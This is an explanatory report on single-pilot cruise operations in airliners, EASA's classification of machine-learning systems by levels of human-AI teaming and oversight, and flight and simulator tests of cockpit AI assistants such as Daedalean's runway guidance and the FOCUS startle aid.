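Zon and Roelen concluded that eMCO's safety equivalence to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA writes, a little more cautiously, that equivalence "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It adds that the study took the current cockpit design as its reference and that the finding holds "within the limits of the research". The agency lists five main problems: detecting incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs.

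The researchers found jobs that the second pilot does now and could not identify anything that would do them equally well. They did not measure an accident rate, and their findings do not prove that eMCO would cause more accidents or that it cannot be made safe. But eMCO has to be at least as safe as the present arrangement, so a lack of evidence counts against it.

The manufacturers could fairly object that the study did not assess the aircraft they intend to build, but the gap in the evidence was largely their own doing. An authority cannot give credit for a safety system that nobody has described to it. The manufacturers told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but did not explain how the monitoring would work or what it could detect. They also did not describe the systems that would help a returning pilot catch up. The researchers therefore combined existing cockpits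 with generic procedures of their own and could not estimate how effective the planned equipment would be.

The conclusion is also about eMCO, although the trade press did not always make this clear. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* reported it as a finding about single-pilot operations, for which the project had only made a preliminary list of risks.

### Manufacturers and pilot unions

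Airbus, Dassault and Embraer joined airlines, regulators and pilots' organisations in the project's consultation group, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). In Zon and Roelen's summary, the manufacturers argue that cockpits are already so highly automated that one pilot can handle long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training would make up for the other pilot's absence. One manufacturer suggested regular visits by cabin crew as a further protection against drowsiness.

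The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, opposes having fewer than two pilots at the controls in any phase of flight. In its 2021 paper *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)*, the ECA argues that pilots prevent accidents in ways that statistics rarely record, and that people adapt to situations the designers did not foresee. It also asks why manufacturers don't put the new technology into two-pilot cockpits if it improves safety. The unions have an obvious interest in pilots' jobs, but the question is a good one, because an aircraft with both the equipment and the second pilot should be safer than one with only the equipment.

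The two sides also differ about the economics. ECA says the industry wants to increase the maximum time on duty "at zero cost". Zon and Roelen assumed limits on flight time would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the aim of using fewer pilots on long flights, since an airline could hardly drop the extra pilots unless rest taken during eMCO counted towards the limits.

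If it did count, waking the other pilot early might mean that the crew could no longer legally reach the destination. Participants in Munich feared that this would discourage a pilot from asking for help, and a first officer may already be reluctant to wake a captain over what might be nothing. The simulator could not reproduce the pressure of the legal limit, yet five of the nine pilots still waited until the last report about the sick passenger to ask for help.

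### EASA's rulemaking and the smart cockpit

EASA had been preparing rules for eMCO, and its strategic safety plan included a section on introducing eMCO safely. In November 2025, EASA deleted that section, citing the study, in its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025). eMCO is therefore no longer among the agency's strategic priorities. The amended plan runs until the end of 2026, and EASA scheduled a full revision for late that year, to apply from 2027.

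The agency has turned to what it calls the "smart cockpit", which would include functions that reduce workload, systems that monitor the crew's performance and alertness and detect incapacitation, and protection against security threats. EASA wants manufacturers to develop these for two-pilot aircraft first and prove their benefit with data from normal flights before it considers new kinds of operation. The pilots' association, ECA, had asked for something similar, but it wants the technology to support two pilots permanently, while EASA leaves open using it to replace one later.

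Starting with two pilots would let researchers run a monitoring system on thousands of ordinary flights and see whether it notices a drowsy pilot before the human colleague it might one day replace. That would provide a far better benchmark than one experiment from 1971. But flights with two pilots awake cannot show how two and a half hours alone affects a pilot, or how well a crew works together when one pilot has just woken up. EASA would still need larger trials with real sleep and a proper comparison group to learn that, and the researchers in Braunschweig could find only five willing crews in ten months.

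## EASA's levels of human-AI teaming

In March 2024, more than a year before the study of single-pilot cruise ended, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, which ranks machine-learning systems by what they do for the pilot and how much authority the pilot keeps. The classification includes a "virtual co-pilot". The paper describes what the agency expects to ask of applicants but is not binding. It covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, so it excludes systems that keep learning in service.

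EASA defines an AI-based system as one that contains at least one machine-learning model. The end user is the person who works with the system in operation, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer.

### The six levels

| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | A display that detects other traffic |
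| 1B: assistance | Helps the end user choose what to do | Full | Suggesting the best diversion |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically, with the end user directing its decisions | Full | Configuring the aircraft for landing |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can override it after an alert | Limited | Several drones under one operator on the ground |
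| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | Fully autonomous flight |

Issue 02 defines all six levels but has objectives only for Levels 1 and 2.

The functions come from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which divided the handling of information into four stages: acquiring it, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine can take over any stage to a low or high degree. A weather radar, for example, does nearly all of the first stage and none of the last. The HARVIS research project later distinguished automation that supports a person's action from automation that performs it. EASA then divided the automatic functions by how closely a person oversees them.

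### Directed, supervised, safeguarded and non-supervised

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Each level from 2A upwards has its own form of oversight:

- **Directed (2A).** The end user can monitor the system's tasks, check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised (2B).** The end user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions fairly independently. The two are supposed to share a picture of the situation.
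- **Safeguarded (3A).** The end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions if safety or security requires it.
- **Non-supervised (3B).** There is no end user, so nobody can override the system.

The difference between directed and supervised operation is easy to miss. A supervising pilot can stop the system from acting, but may learn of a decision only when the system starts to carry it out.

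An applicant can place a system by working upwards through the boundary tests:

1. **Does it help the end user choose a course of action?** A system that only organises, combines or predicts information is 1A. One that offers options is 1B, even if the pilot can only accept a suggested radio frequency or change it.
2. **Does it act automatically?** If so, it is at least 2A. This covers a system that decides whether to continue an automatic landing, as long as the pilot can overrule it, and also one that carries out a plan the pilot has chosen.
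3. **Can it take over some decisions, share situation awareness and change the division of tasks in real time?** That makes it 2B.
4. **Can the end user override it only when safety requires?** That makes it 3A.
5. **Is there no end user at all?** That makes it 3B.

An applicant who is unsure which level applies should assume the higher one. EASA also wants applicants to classify a task, such as choosing a diversion airport, as the end user sees it, rather than classify each small function underneath. Otherwise, a system could get a high level because of functions that nobody was meant to supervise.

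These tests are fairly easy to apply to a decision aid. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer says the pilot remains the decision-maker, so it would probably be Level 1B.

The second test is ambiguous. EASA writes in its overview that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in a note on the boundaries it allows a Level 1 system to act automatically and calls this irrelevant to the classification. Suppose a pilot confirms a suggested frequency and the system then tunes the radio. This is 2A under the overview but could remain 1B under the note. The rule about doubtful cases would presumably make it 2A.

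### Why the level does not change in flight

EASA assigns a system that meets several levels the highest one it can reach with its full capability, and that level stays fixed. In other schemes, the level of automation can change between phases of flight or after a failure. The Boeing 777's autothrottle did much less for the pilots once it went into HOLD. If it had contained a machine-learning model, its AI level would have stayed the same when its mode changed in flight.

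The AI level and the assurance level together determine which objectives the developer must meet before the aircraft flies. If a virtual co-pilot takes over decisions on only one flight in a hundred, the developer still has to design and test it for that flight.

A system's AI level indicates little about how dangerous it is. EASA points out that even a 1A system could be safety-critical, and it separately limits how critical a machine-learning component may be. The level also doesn't improve a pilot's mode awareness in flight.

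### Cooperation and collaboration

Issue 02 uses "human-AI teaming" for both 2A and 2B. In cooperation (2A), the system helps end users achieve their own goals. It follows a preset division of tasks and reports what it decides and does. The end user and the system need not share an understanding of the situation, and EASA does not consider communication essential.

In collaboration (2B), the end user and the system pursue a shared goal. Communication is essential because they can change strategy or swap tasks as the situation develops. EASA uses the term "shared situation awareness" here, but accepts that a machine has no awareness. The system instead has a "situation representation", which is processed data about the aircraft, its surroundings and the end user. It can use this data to project what will happen next.

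Two further terms describe how the work is divided. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that could be assigned to either the end user or the system. The allocation pattern is the set assigned to the system at a given moment. A system for managing altitude might control flaps, thrust and attitude during the initial climb, but only speed in cruise. These are two patterns within one scheme. The scheme is fixed at both levels, while the pattern is preset at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A system that always takes over the same tasks at the same point in the flight therefore seems to be cooperating (2A), even though its tasks change during the flight.

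### EASA's descent example

EASA illustrates collaboration with a descent in which the pilot and the system share the goal of managing the flight profile. The system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, and the pilot controls attitude and trim. Each task has to be complete in itself, and the pilot and the system can never have the same task at the same time.

This division of work does not by itself make the system 2B, as two invented variants show.

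In the first, the procedures always assign control of speed to the system and control of attitude to the pilot. The pilot sets a target of 280 knots. The system holds that speed, shows how it is moving the throttles and airbrakes, and lets the pilot overrule any movement. This is Level 2A because the division of tasks is preset and the pilot directs the decisions.

In the second, a controller asks for a faster descent while the pilot is dealing with an electrical fault. The system calculates that the aircraft will arrive too high, proposes a higher speed and offers to take over attitude and trim. The pilot agrees, and takes both back five minutes later. The system is 2B because it helps set the strategy and the division of tasks changes in real time. It would still be 2B on flights where nothing unusual happened and it behaved exactly like the system in the first variant. An ordinary autothrottle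 that held 280 knots would have no AI level, because it contains no machine-learning model.

The rule that tasks must be separate is harder to follow in the air than on paper, because pitch affects speed. If the pilot makes the descent one degree steeper and nothing else changes, the aircraft at first accelerates by about:

9.81 × sin 1° ≈ 0.17 m/s², or 20 knots per minute

The system has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes to compensate. If the engines are already at idle and the airbrakes are fully out, it can't hold the speed, regardless of the allocation pattern. On Asiana flight 214, the pilot flying had taken over control of speed without realising it. A clear list of tasks would help with that kind of confusion, but the pilot also needs to know when the system can no longer perform its tasks.

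### What the human-factors objectives require

For Level 1A, EASA considers the existing flight-deck rule and its guidance sufficient, because the pilot's work barely changes. Objectives on explanation apply from 1B and most of the others from Level 2. There are 44 in all, and many come with "anticipated" means of compliance:

| Subject | Objectives | What the applicant has to provide | Evidence EASA suggests |
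|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | EXP-10 to EXP-19 | Clear, relevant, valid and timely explanations | A definition of the need, detail and timing for each output; no method for proving validity |
| Teaming and task allocation | HF-01 to HF-09 | A shared picture, cross-checks, alternative plans and changes of task | Mostly a description of design features |
| Communication | HF-10 to HF-25 | Usable speech, gestures and other channels | A demonstration that the system detects misinterpretation in scenarios where it could arise |
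| Error management | HF-26 to HF-30 | Fewer errors, and ways to detect and correct the rest | Human error analysis, user tests and a review of procedures |
| Failure management | HF-31 to HF-34 | A diagnosis, a proposed solution and help with carrying it out | Alerts, instructions and failure logs |

#### Explanation

An explanation should let the pilot judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. It might give the goal, the sources of data or any trade-off between cost and risk. The applicant must decide when the pilot should get it. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. EASA counts training as a form of explanation, since pilots who know how a system works can often infer why it made a decision.

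EASA suggests that pilots who trust a system may need less detail. Showing less detail saves their attention when they are busy, but the pilots most likely to accept a wrong answer may then see the least evidence against it.

Two objectives deal with the limits of the model. The system monitors whether it is operating in the conditions its developers prepared it for, and how confident it is in its output. Training must cover what pilots should do when either monitor shows a problem. The end user must also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them, and the system safety rule has almost the same requirement.

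#### Task allocation

The objectives on task allocation allow both large and small changes. A pilot might hand the radio to the system for the rest of the flight, or ask it to run one check during a busy minute. The applicant must make sure the pilot knows which tasks are the pilot's and which are the system's.

Some teaming objectives require the system to monitor the pilot. It should recognise when the pilot has fixed on a poor plan, argue for a better one, and respond if the pilot refuses. In time-critical situations it should detect poor decisions, perhaps partly from stress in the pilot's voice. Such a system might have helped the pilot in the Munich experiment who chose Lisbon after overlooking that it was closed. EASA accepts that a decision can only be judged on the information available at the time. It does not specify how many poor decisions the system has to catch, or how often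 it may interrupt a good one.

#### Communication

Most of the communication objectives concern speech. The system should show that it has understood the pilot. It should also detect when the pilot has misunderstood it, by comparing the pilot's reply and use of the controls with the expected response. It can then repeat the message, ask a question or switch to a display. It should keep quiet while others are talking, unless it has something more urgent to report.

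EASA warns that human-like speech can lead people to expect too much of a system. It also describes a restricted language with a fixed syntax, similar to radio calls, in which errors are easier to spot but pilots have to remember the commands. If noise or stress makes speech recognition unreliable, the system has to offer another way to communicate, and a mute button is not enough.

#### Errors by the end user

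EASA expects AI-based systems to create new opportunities for error. A pilot may accept a wrong answer uncritically, or leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it. Frequent requests for approval also give pilots more chances to press the wrong button.

The suggested evidence here is more demanding than for the other subjects. It includes tests with as broad a range of expected end users as possible, which would be a clear improvement on testing with the manufacturer's own test pilots.

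The applicant should show through user trials that the pilot's picture of the situation matches the system's. But the two can match and both be wrong. Under another objective, the system should be able to change its picture at the pilot's request, which makes this problem worse. The crew of Air France flight 447 never diagnosed the stall, so a useful assistant would have had to keep disagreeing with them. A better trial would compare both pictures with the true state of the aircraft.

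### Does anything measure the team?

None of the 44 objectives requires the applicant to assess how well the pilot and system perform together, or whether they do better than either would alone. EASA comes closest in a comment on cross-checking, which applies when an AI-based system replaces one of two people. The applicant should then review the procedures to ensure that checks are at least as effective as they were with two humans. This compares two teams, much like the test for single-pilot cruise, but EASA gives no measure of effectiveness and requires only a review.

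Issue 02 also has the broader aim that systems containing AI should be at least as safe as traditional ones. An applicant would pursue this through the safety assessment and the assurance of the model, neither of which measures how well a human and an AI work as a team.

The missing comparison matters because adding a pilot can make a good system worse. Suppose the system alone chooses the right diversion airport in a share *s* of cases. The pilot corrects a share *c* of its errors, but wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct choices. Together they are right in this share of cases:

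*s*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *s*)*c*

Here is the result with invented figures, if the pilot corrects half of the system's errors:

| Who decides | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 90% |
| System alone | 95% |
| Together, if the pilot wrongly overrules 5% of correct choices | 92.8% |
| Together, if the pilot wrongly overrules 1% of correct choices | 96.6% |

The team does better than the system alone only if *w* is below (1 − *s*)*c* ÷ *s*, which is about 2.6% here. A pilot who catches half of the system's mistakes still does more harm than good if they overrule correct advice even slightly more often than that. None of the evidence in Issue 02 would distinguish between these two pilots.

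Such a comparison would need about 1,800 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 95% and 92.8% at the usual level of significance. The Munich experiment had 18 runs in total. A smaller trial could still detect a large effect. The scenarios could also include deliberately wrong advice to measure how often pilots catch it.

EASA wants systems in service to record enough data to show when they deviate from their expected behaviour, whether they are operating alone or interacting with an end user. For accident investigations, the record should also show when cooperation or collaboration broke down. After approval, analysts could use these data to study how well pilots and systems perform together, provided they could establish which decisions were right.

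### Weaknesses of the scheme

In the model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a system can have a different degree of automation at each stage, whereas EASA assigns it a single level. Two systems can therefore get the same level even if one analyses weather much better and the other makes more important decisions. A single level is still defensible as a consistent reference for choosing objectives across aviation, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of safety or sophistication. The applicant describes the system in much more detail elsewhere.

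Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that methods for dividing tasks between people and machines wrongly treat automation as a substitute for human work. In their view, automation changes the work that people do, so designers should ask how people and automation can get along. Collaboration at 2B comes closer to this than cooperation does, but both levels start from a list of tasks to allocate, and the descent example shows how the tasks on such a list can interfere with each other.

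EASA defines authority by what the end user is able to do. At level 2A, the pilot has "full" authority because the design lets the pilot check every decision and stop every action. The pilots of Asiana flight 214 also had full authority over their thrust levers. Whether pilots use their authority depends on their attention, understanding and time, which the level does not measure. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) agrees that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

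EASA conceded in 2024 that machine learning might not yet be able to do everything that some of the objectives described, and that nobody fully understood how complex a team of humans and AI-based systems would be.

### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The agency is developing binding rules separately, and in September it had yet to respond to comments on a 2025 proposal, according to Ryan.

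The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards for good results, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit base of knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, the guidance also covers large language models but not conventional programs with hand-written rules. An ordinary autothrottle would therefore still have no AI level.

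#### Level 0 and the meaning of teaming

Level 0 is for AI that gathers and analyses information "without link to decision-making", in EASA's words. It differs from Level 1 in having no direct contact with an end user. In Issue 02, the lowest level was 1A, so software that processed sensor data in the background had no obvious place.

A system's level can depend on what counts as a link to a decision. A machine-learning filter that cleans up angle-of-attack readings before they reach a flight-control function like MCAS would have no contact with the pilots, but an error in it could make the aircraft pitch down. The filter should be above Level 0 if decisions by other equipment count, but might not be if only human decisions do. Its assurance level should reflect the danger in either case, but the human-factors objectives could be overlooked, just as Boeing never identified MCAS as subject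 to the flight-deck rule.

"Human-AI teaming" also seems to have a narrower meaning. In Issue 02 it covered both cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B), but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* gives it as another name for 2B alone. This would fit the definitions better, since a 2A system follows preset tasks and communicates too little to be much of a teammate. The distinction between 2A and 2B otherwise appears unchanged, and the end user can still override the system at any time.

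#### Oversight at Level 3

Issue 02 defined Level 3 but set no objectives for it. The new issue explores operations in which the end user is remote or absent and the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight for this level. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system", rather than a person, does the monitoring. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

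Remote oversight depends on the system alerting the person on the ground. That person may never learn of an error the system cannot detect, and even when an alert is timely, they may not have been following the flight. The captains in the Munich experiment also had to catch up, but they returned to a colleague who could brief them.

Delegated oversight, in which one machine monitors another, avoids human fatigue and slow reactions, but the applicant would have to show that the two systems are unlikely to fail together. If developers trained both on similar data, both might make the same error in an unusual situation. It is also hard to see how delegated oversight amounts to human oversight, unless the law counts the role of the people who designed the monitoring system.

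## Machine-learning assistants tried in the cockpit

The machine-learning systems closest to real cockpits are much simpler than a virtual co-pilot. A Swiss company, Daedalean, uses cameras to find runways and other aircraft, and a European research project has built an aid for startled pilots. The published tests mostly cover how well the models work, and often rely on assumptions about how well pilots work with them.

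### Finding a runway with a camera

Daedalean's landing system guides a small aircraft towards a runway using one forward-facing camera. The company first worked with EASA on two studies of how to assure neural networks, published in 2020 and 2021. The studies extended the usual development process for aircraft systems with steps for collecting data, training a model and checking both. Daedalean then tried the extended process on its landing system in a year-long project with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes that project. Company staff wrote the report, and it is not FAA policy.

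The system works like this:

1. The camera takes six images a second. One neural network finds runways in them, and the pilot selects one.
2. A second network looks at a small crop of the image, 128 pixels square, and estimates six measurements of the runway's shape, such as its vanishing point.
3. Conventional software combines these with the runway's width, which it gets from a database, to calculate where the aircraft is. It needs the width because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one further away.
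4. A filter smooths the result, and a display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path.

The second network consists of four networks, which Daedalean trained from different random starting points. If their outputs disagree, the system rates its answer as less certain. A separate monitor should reject images unlike those in the training data. Daedalean designed the system for daylight, visibility of at least 4 kilometres, and distances between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway.

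### The flight tests in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the system in a Cessna 182. The pilot made 18 approaches over two flights, plus a landing at the end of each flight. Two FAA staff on board watched the output on a tablet. Daedalean asked them to check whether the outline on the screen matched the real runway, how far away it appeared and whether it dropped out, and to note any human-factors concerns. The criteria did not include comparing how the pilot flew with and without the guidance.

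On the first approach, the guidance started 1.9 nautical miles out and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. Daedalean had trained the system on 25 earlier approaches to that runway, so Vero Beach, which was not in the training data, was a harder test. The system worked on all three approaches to one runway there, but on only two of four to the parallel runway. On the other two, the wrong runway came into view first, and the system gave no guidance because its uncertainty was too high.

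The system also lost the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns, because the test computer could search for it only every 1.4 seconds. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. In the evening, the FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect, probably on the final landing, which took place in less light than Daedalean had designed for. The camera's short exposure also made the images darker than what the pilots saw.

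For parallel runways, Daedalean planned to display every runway the system finds and ask the pilot to confirm the right one. This safeguard depends on the pilot choosing correctly, and the company's own fault analysis lists "incorrect runway selected by crew" as a possible cause of wrong guidance.

The most instructive error occurred on an approach where the system slightly underestimated both the distance to the runway and the aircraft's height, because the database had the wrong runway width. If a runway is 32 metres wide and the database says 30, all the calculated distances are about 6% too short, and an aircraft at 320 feet appears to be at 300. The outline on the screen would still fit the runway perfectly, so a pilot who checked it would find nothing wrong. The error was fairly harmless because the angle of the approach was still about right.

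Daedalean had not finished the monitor for unfamiliar images and had switched it off for the flights. In a later test on recorded images, the monitor separated real runways from false detections with 98.6% precision and 96.4% recall.

### Measuring the network's errors

Daedalean measured the second network's errors relative to the uncertainty the network predicted. If the network estimates an angle with an uncertainty of 1 degree and is wrong by 2 degrees, the normalised error is 2. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the normalised errors should average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. On images kept out of training, the averages for the six measurements ranged from −0.11 to 0.28 and the standard deviations from 0.51 to 0.73. The network was therefore slightly biased on some measurements and overestimated its uncertainty.

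Balduzzi and colleagues then calculated how well these results would hold for new images. If a million test images gave the same averages, the true averages would lie within about 0.03 of them, with 99.99999% confidence. Collecting a million images would take about 46 hours of approaches, and labeling them would take 20 people roughly six weeks.

This calculation makes the margin too narrow because it treats each image as independent evidence. The network's errors lasted about three seconds, or 18 images, so a million images count as only about 55,000 independent ones. The margin would then be about four times as wide (√18 ≈ 4.2), or 0.12, which is still quite small. But Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of the calculation because the errors there were clearly biased, probably for lack of training data. A million images of familiar runways are little help in predicting how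 the system would do at the next runway like that one, so the number of different runways probably matters more than the number of images.

The data also had gaps. The researchers divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 boxes, and about 300 of them contained no images. Many of the empty boxes represented positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as steep approaches far off to one side. Pilots might especially want help in these positions.

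### The pilot as a safeguard against wrong guidance

The same report includes a hazard analysis for two versions of the system, one that advises a pilot and one that lands the aircraft without a pilot. EASA's 2021 guidance used the advisory version as an example of Level 1A. The table compares some of the classifications.

| Failure, with no alert | Advising a pilot | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot detect a runway | Minor | Minor |
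| Landing guidance disappears | Minor | Hazardous |
| Landing guidance is wrong | Major | Catastrophic |
| The system's self-monitoring stops | Major | Catastrophic |
| **Assurance level for guidance** | **C** | **A** |

The network could be identical in both versions. Balduzzi and colleagues rate wrong guidance as only "major" in the advisory version because they assume that the pilot will notice it by looking outside and correct the approach. Without a pilot, they write, an independent system would have to make that check.

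The assumption is plausible for a large error on a clear day, but the analysis is about guidance that "seems correct to the crew", which a pilot has least reason to doubt. Pilots also have little time. At 90 knots, an aircraft takes 68 seconds to fly from 2 nautical miles out to 0.3, where it is only about 100 feet up on a normal descent. The Asiana crew had a clear view of the runway and still did not correct their approach in time.

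The project did not test whether pilots would notice, because Daedalean left the display's symbols and the pilot's interaction with it outside the report's scope. Even the "major" classification looks doubtful, because the reason given for it, a "large reduction of safety margins", is how the FAA normally describes a hazardous failure condition. This may be loose wording in a research example, but in a real application the authority would have to settle the classification, because a hazardous condition calls for level B.

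### Detecting other aircraft

Daedalean developed its other main product, PilotEye, with Avidyne. The system has one camera facing forward and one on each side, and a neural network searches the images for other aircraft. Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021 and arranged for EASA to assess the system at the same time, according to AIN (2022). A version for helicopters is called Ailumina Vista.

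Unlike TCAS, PilotEye does not rely on transponders, so it can detect drones, birds and aircraft that lack a working transponder. It also does not tell the pilot what to do. Avidyne (2023) calls it a "second set of eyes" and states that spotting traffic remains the pilot's responsibility.

It can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles and a small drone at a few hundred yards, according to Aerospace Testing International. If two aircraft fly straight at each other at 120 knots each, 2 miles gives the pilot about 26 seconds, which is similar to the warning TCAS gives. But the pilot has to find the other aircraft, judge whether it is a threat and choose a manoeuvre, whereas TCAS supplies the manoeuvre. At 120 knots, an aircraft would reach a hovering drone 300 yards ahead in less than 5 seconds. The designers of TCAS allowed 5 seconds just for a pilot to start following an instruction.

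Detection range therefore measures the performance of the cameras and the network. To find out whether PilotEye prevents collisions, researchers would need to measure how much sooner pilots see traffic with it and whether they look outside less. A pilot who relies on the display may miss an aircraft that the network missed. Avidyne wants to eventually connect the system to an autopilot, which would remove most of the delay but make a false detection more serious.

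### An aid for startled pilots

HAIKU, a research project funded by the European Union, has developed several assistants for pilots, controllers and airports. One of them, FOCUS, helps a lone pilot after a sudden shock such as a lightning strike. The startle can impair the pilot's thinking for perhaps 20 seconds. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), FOCUS uses sensors on the pilot's body and a machine-learning model to detect startle. It then checks whether the pilot is looking at the relevant reading and, if not, highlights it on the displays.

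Commercial pilots tried FOCUS in a simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. In December 2023, shortly after the first series of trials, the design team spent a day going through a list of human-factors questions. The full list has 165 questions, 51 of which overlap with EASA's objectives. They cover topics such as who is responsible for what, how the pilot makes sense of the system's output, and how the pilot and the system recover from errors. The questions are for designers and are not a certification test.

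The session raised 27 issues. The team considered showing more clearly whether FOCUS was on, using sound to direct the pilot's attention, and measuring workload in the next trials. It also asked whether the highlighting might interfere with other alerts, and how a pilot following it would keep track of the wider situation. Many questions about training and introducing the system at an airline were still unanswered. The review was useful for improving the design, but a list of issues cannot show whether pilots recovered faster with FOCUS than without it.

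That requires the startle detection, the choice of what to highlight, and the pilot's response to the highlighting all to work. Research on startle detection has continued. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), which has co-authors at ENAC, found that machine learning could reliably predict both startle and surprise from bodily signals. The distinction matters because the two affect pilots differently.

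Good results in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary flights, where startle is rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pilot is badly startled once in 1,000 flight hours, and that a detector checks every minute and gives a false alarm on 1% of checks. It would give about 600 false alarms for each real event (1,000 × 60 × 0.01). A detector for routine use would need a very low false-alarm rate, or the aid it triggers would have to be so unobtrusive that false alarms did not matter.

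Choosing what to highlight could be even harder, because the system has to identify what is wrong with the aircraft. On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor produced a false stall warning and bad airspeed readings, so an aid that relied on those readings could have directed the captain to the wrong problem. The Asiana crew would have benefited from a highlighted airspeed, but they were calm for most of the time it was falling, so a system triggered by signs of startle would probably have come on too late.

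### Comparing pilots with and without an assistant

HAIKU did set out to study the team, and DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists controlled experiments on the assistants' "team performance" in normal and emergency scenarios among the project's aims. For FOCUS, a comparison with pilots who have had better training might be fairer than the obvious one with pilots who have no aid.

In a study published by EASA, forty KLM pilots trained in a classroom and a simulator to use a technique for managing startle, and then flew test scenarios. Assessors scored them with the airline's own system for rating behaviour, and pilots who applied the technique were more effective on key behaviours. All forty were volunteers, who may have been unusually willing to use what they had learned. Still, the technique needs no sensors and gives no false alarms, so an AI-based aid should have to outperform it.

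A good experiment on landing guidance would have some pilots fly without the system, some with correct guidance and some with subtly wrong guidance. The system could also fly the same approaches through an autopilot, to show what the pilot adds. Researchers could use the Florida flights to choose realistic faults, such as locking onto the parallel runway. They would measure how long pilots followed the wrong guidance, and whether pilots with correct guidance flew better than those with none.

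Such an experiment would be manageable if the effect were large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe approaches from 20% to 5%, researchers would need about 75 pilots in each group. That is more than KLM's forty and far more than the nine crews in the Munich study of single-pilot cruise, but it is much less work than collecting and labelling a million images. The experiment could reveal that pilots often miss wrong guidance, but it would not show that they catch it often enough to justify a lower assurance level.

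### What authorities have approved

No safety-critical machine-learning function for the cockpit is known to have been approved as of late 2026, though several have seemed close. At a conference in October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow a first Level 1 approval in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*).

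Daedalean's traffic detection system was the leading candidate to become the first certified machine-learning application in the cockpit. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, wrote that certification was expected in early 2025. By June 2025 the expected date had moved to the end of the year, according to AIN (2025), and the FAA and EASA had completed two of their four planned audits. The company was aiming for assurance level C. In October 2025, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

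In January 2026 Destinus, which also works on defence, completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) said the work on civil aviation would continue. It is unconfirmed whether the authorities have since approved either version of the traffic detector.

Runway overrun alerting systems warn a crew that the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named them as a likely first use of AI, ahead of traffic detection. In July 2026 EASA approved one for Embraer's E2 airliners, after Brazil's authority had done so. Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026), reporting the European approval, describes a system that calculates the stopping distance from the aircraft's speed, weight, flaps and brakes and the state of the runway, which a conventional program can do. The "predictive algorithms" mentioned in AIN's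 *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) could also be conventional, so this approval does not count as a first for machine learning.

| Function | Machine learning | AI level | Assurance level | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detection (PilotEye, Ailumina Vista) | Yes | 1A under EASA's definitions | C, planned | Under review in 2025; approval unconfirmed |
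| Runway overrun alerting (Embraer E2) | Not stated | None, if conventional | Not stated | Approved by EASA in July 2026 |
| Landing guidance (Daedalean) | Yes | 1A with a pilot | C, in a research example | Prototype flown in 2021 |
| Startle aid (FOCUS) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Simulator trials |

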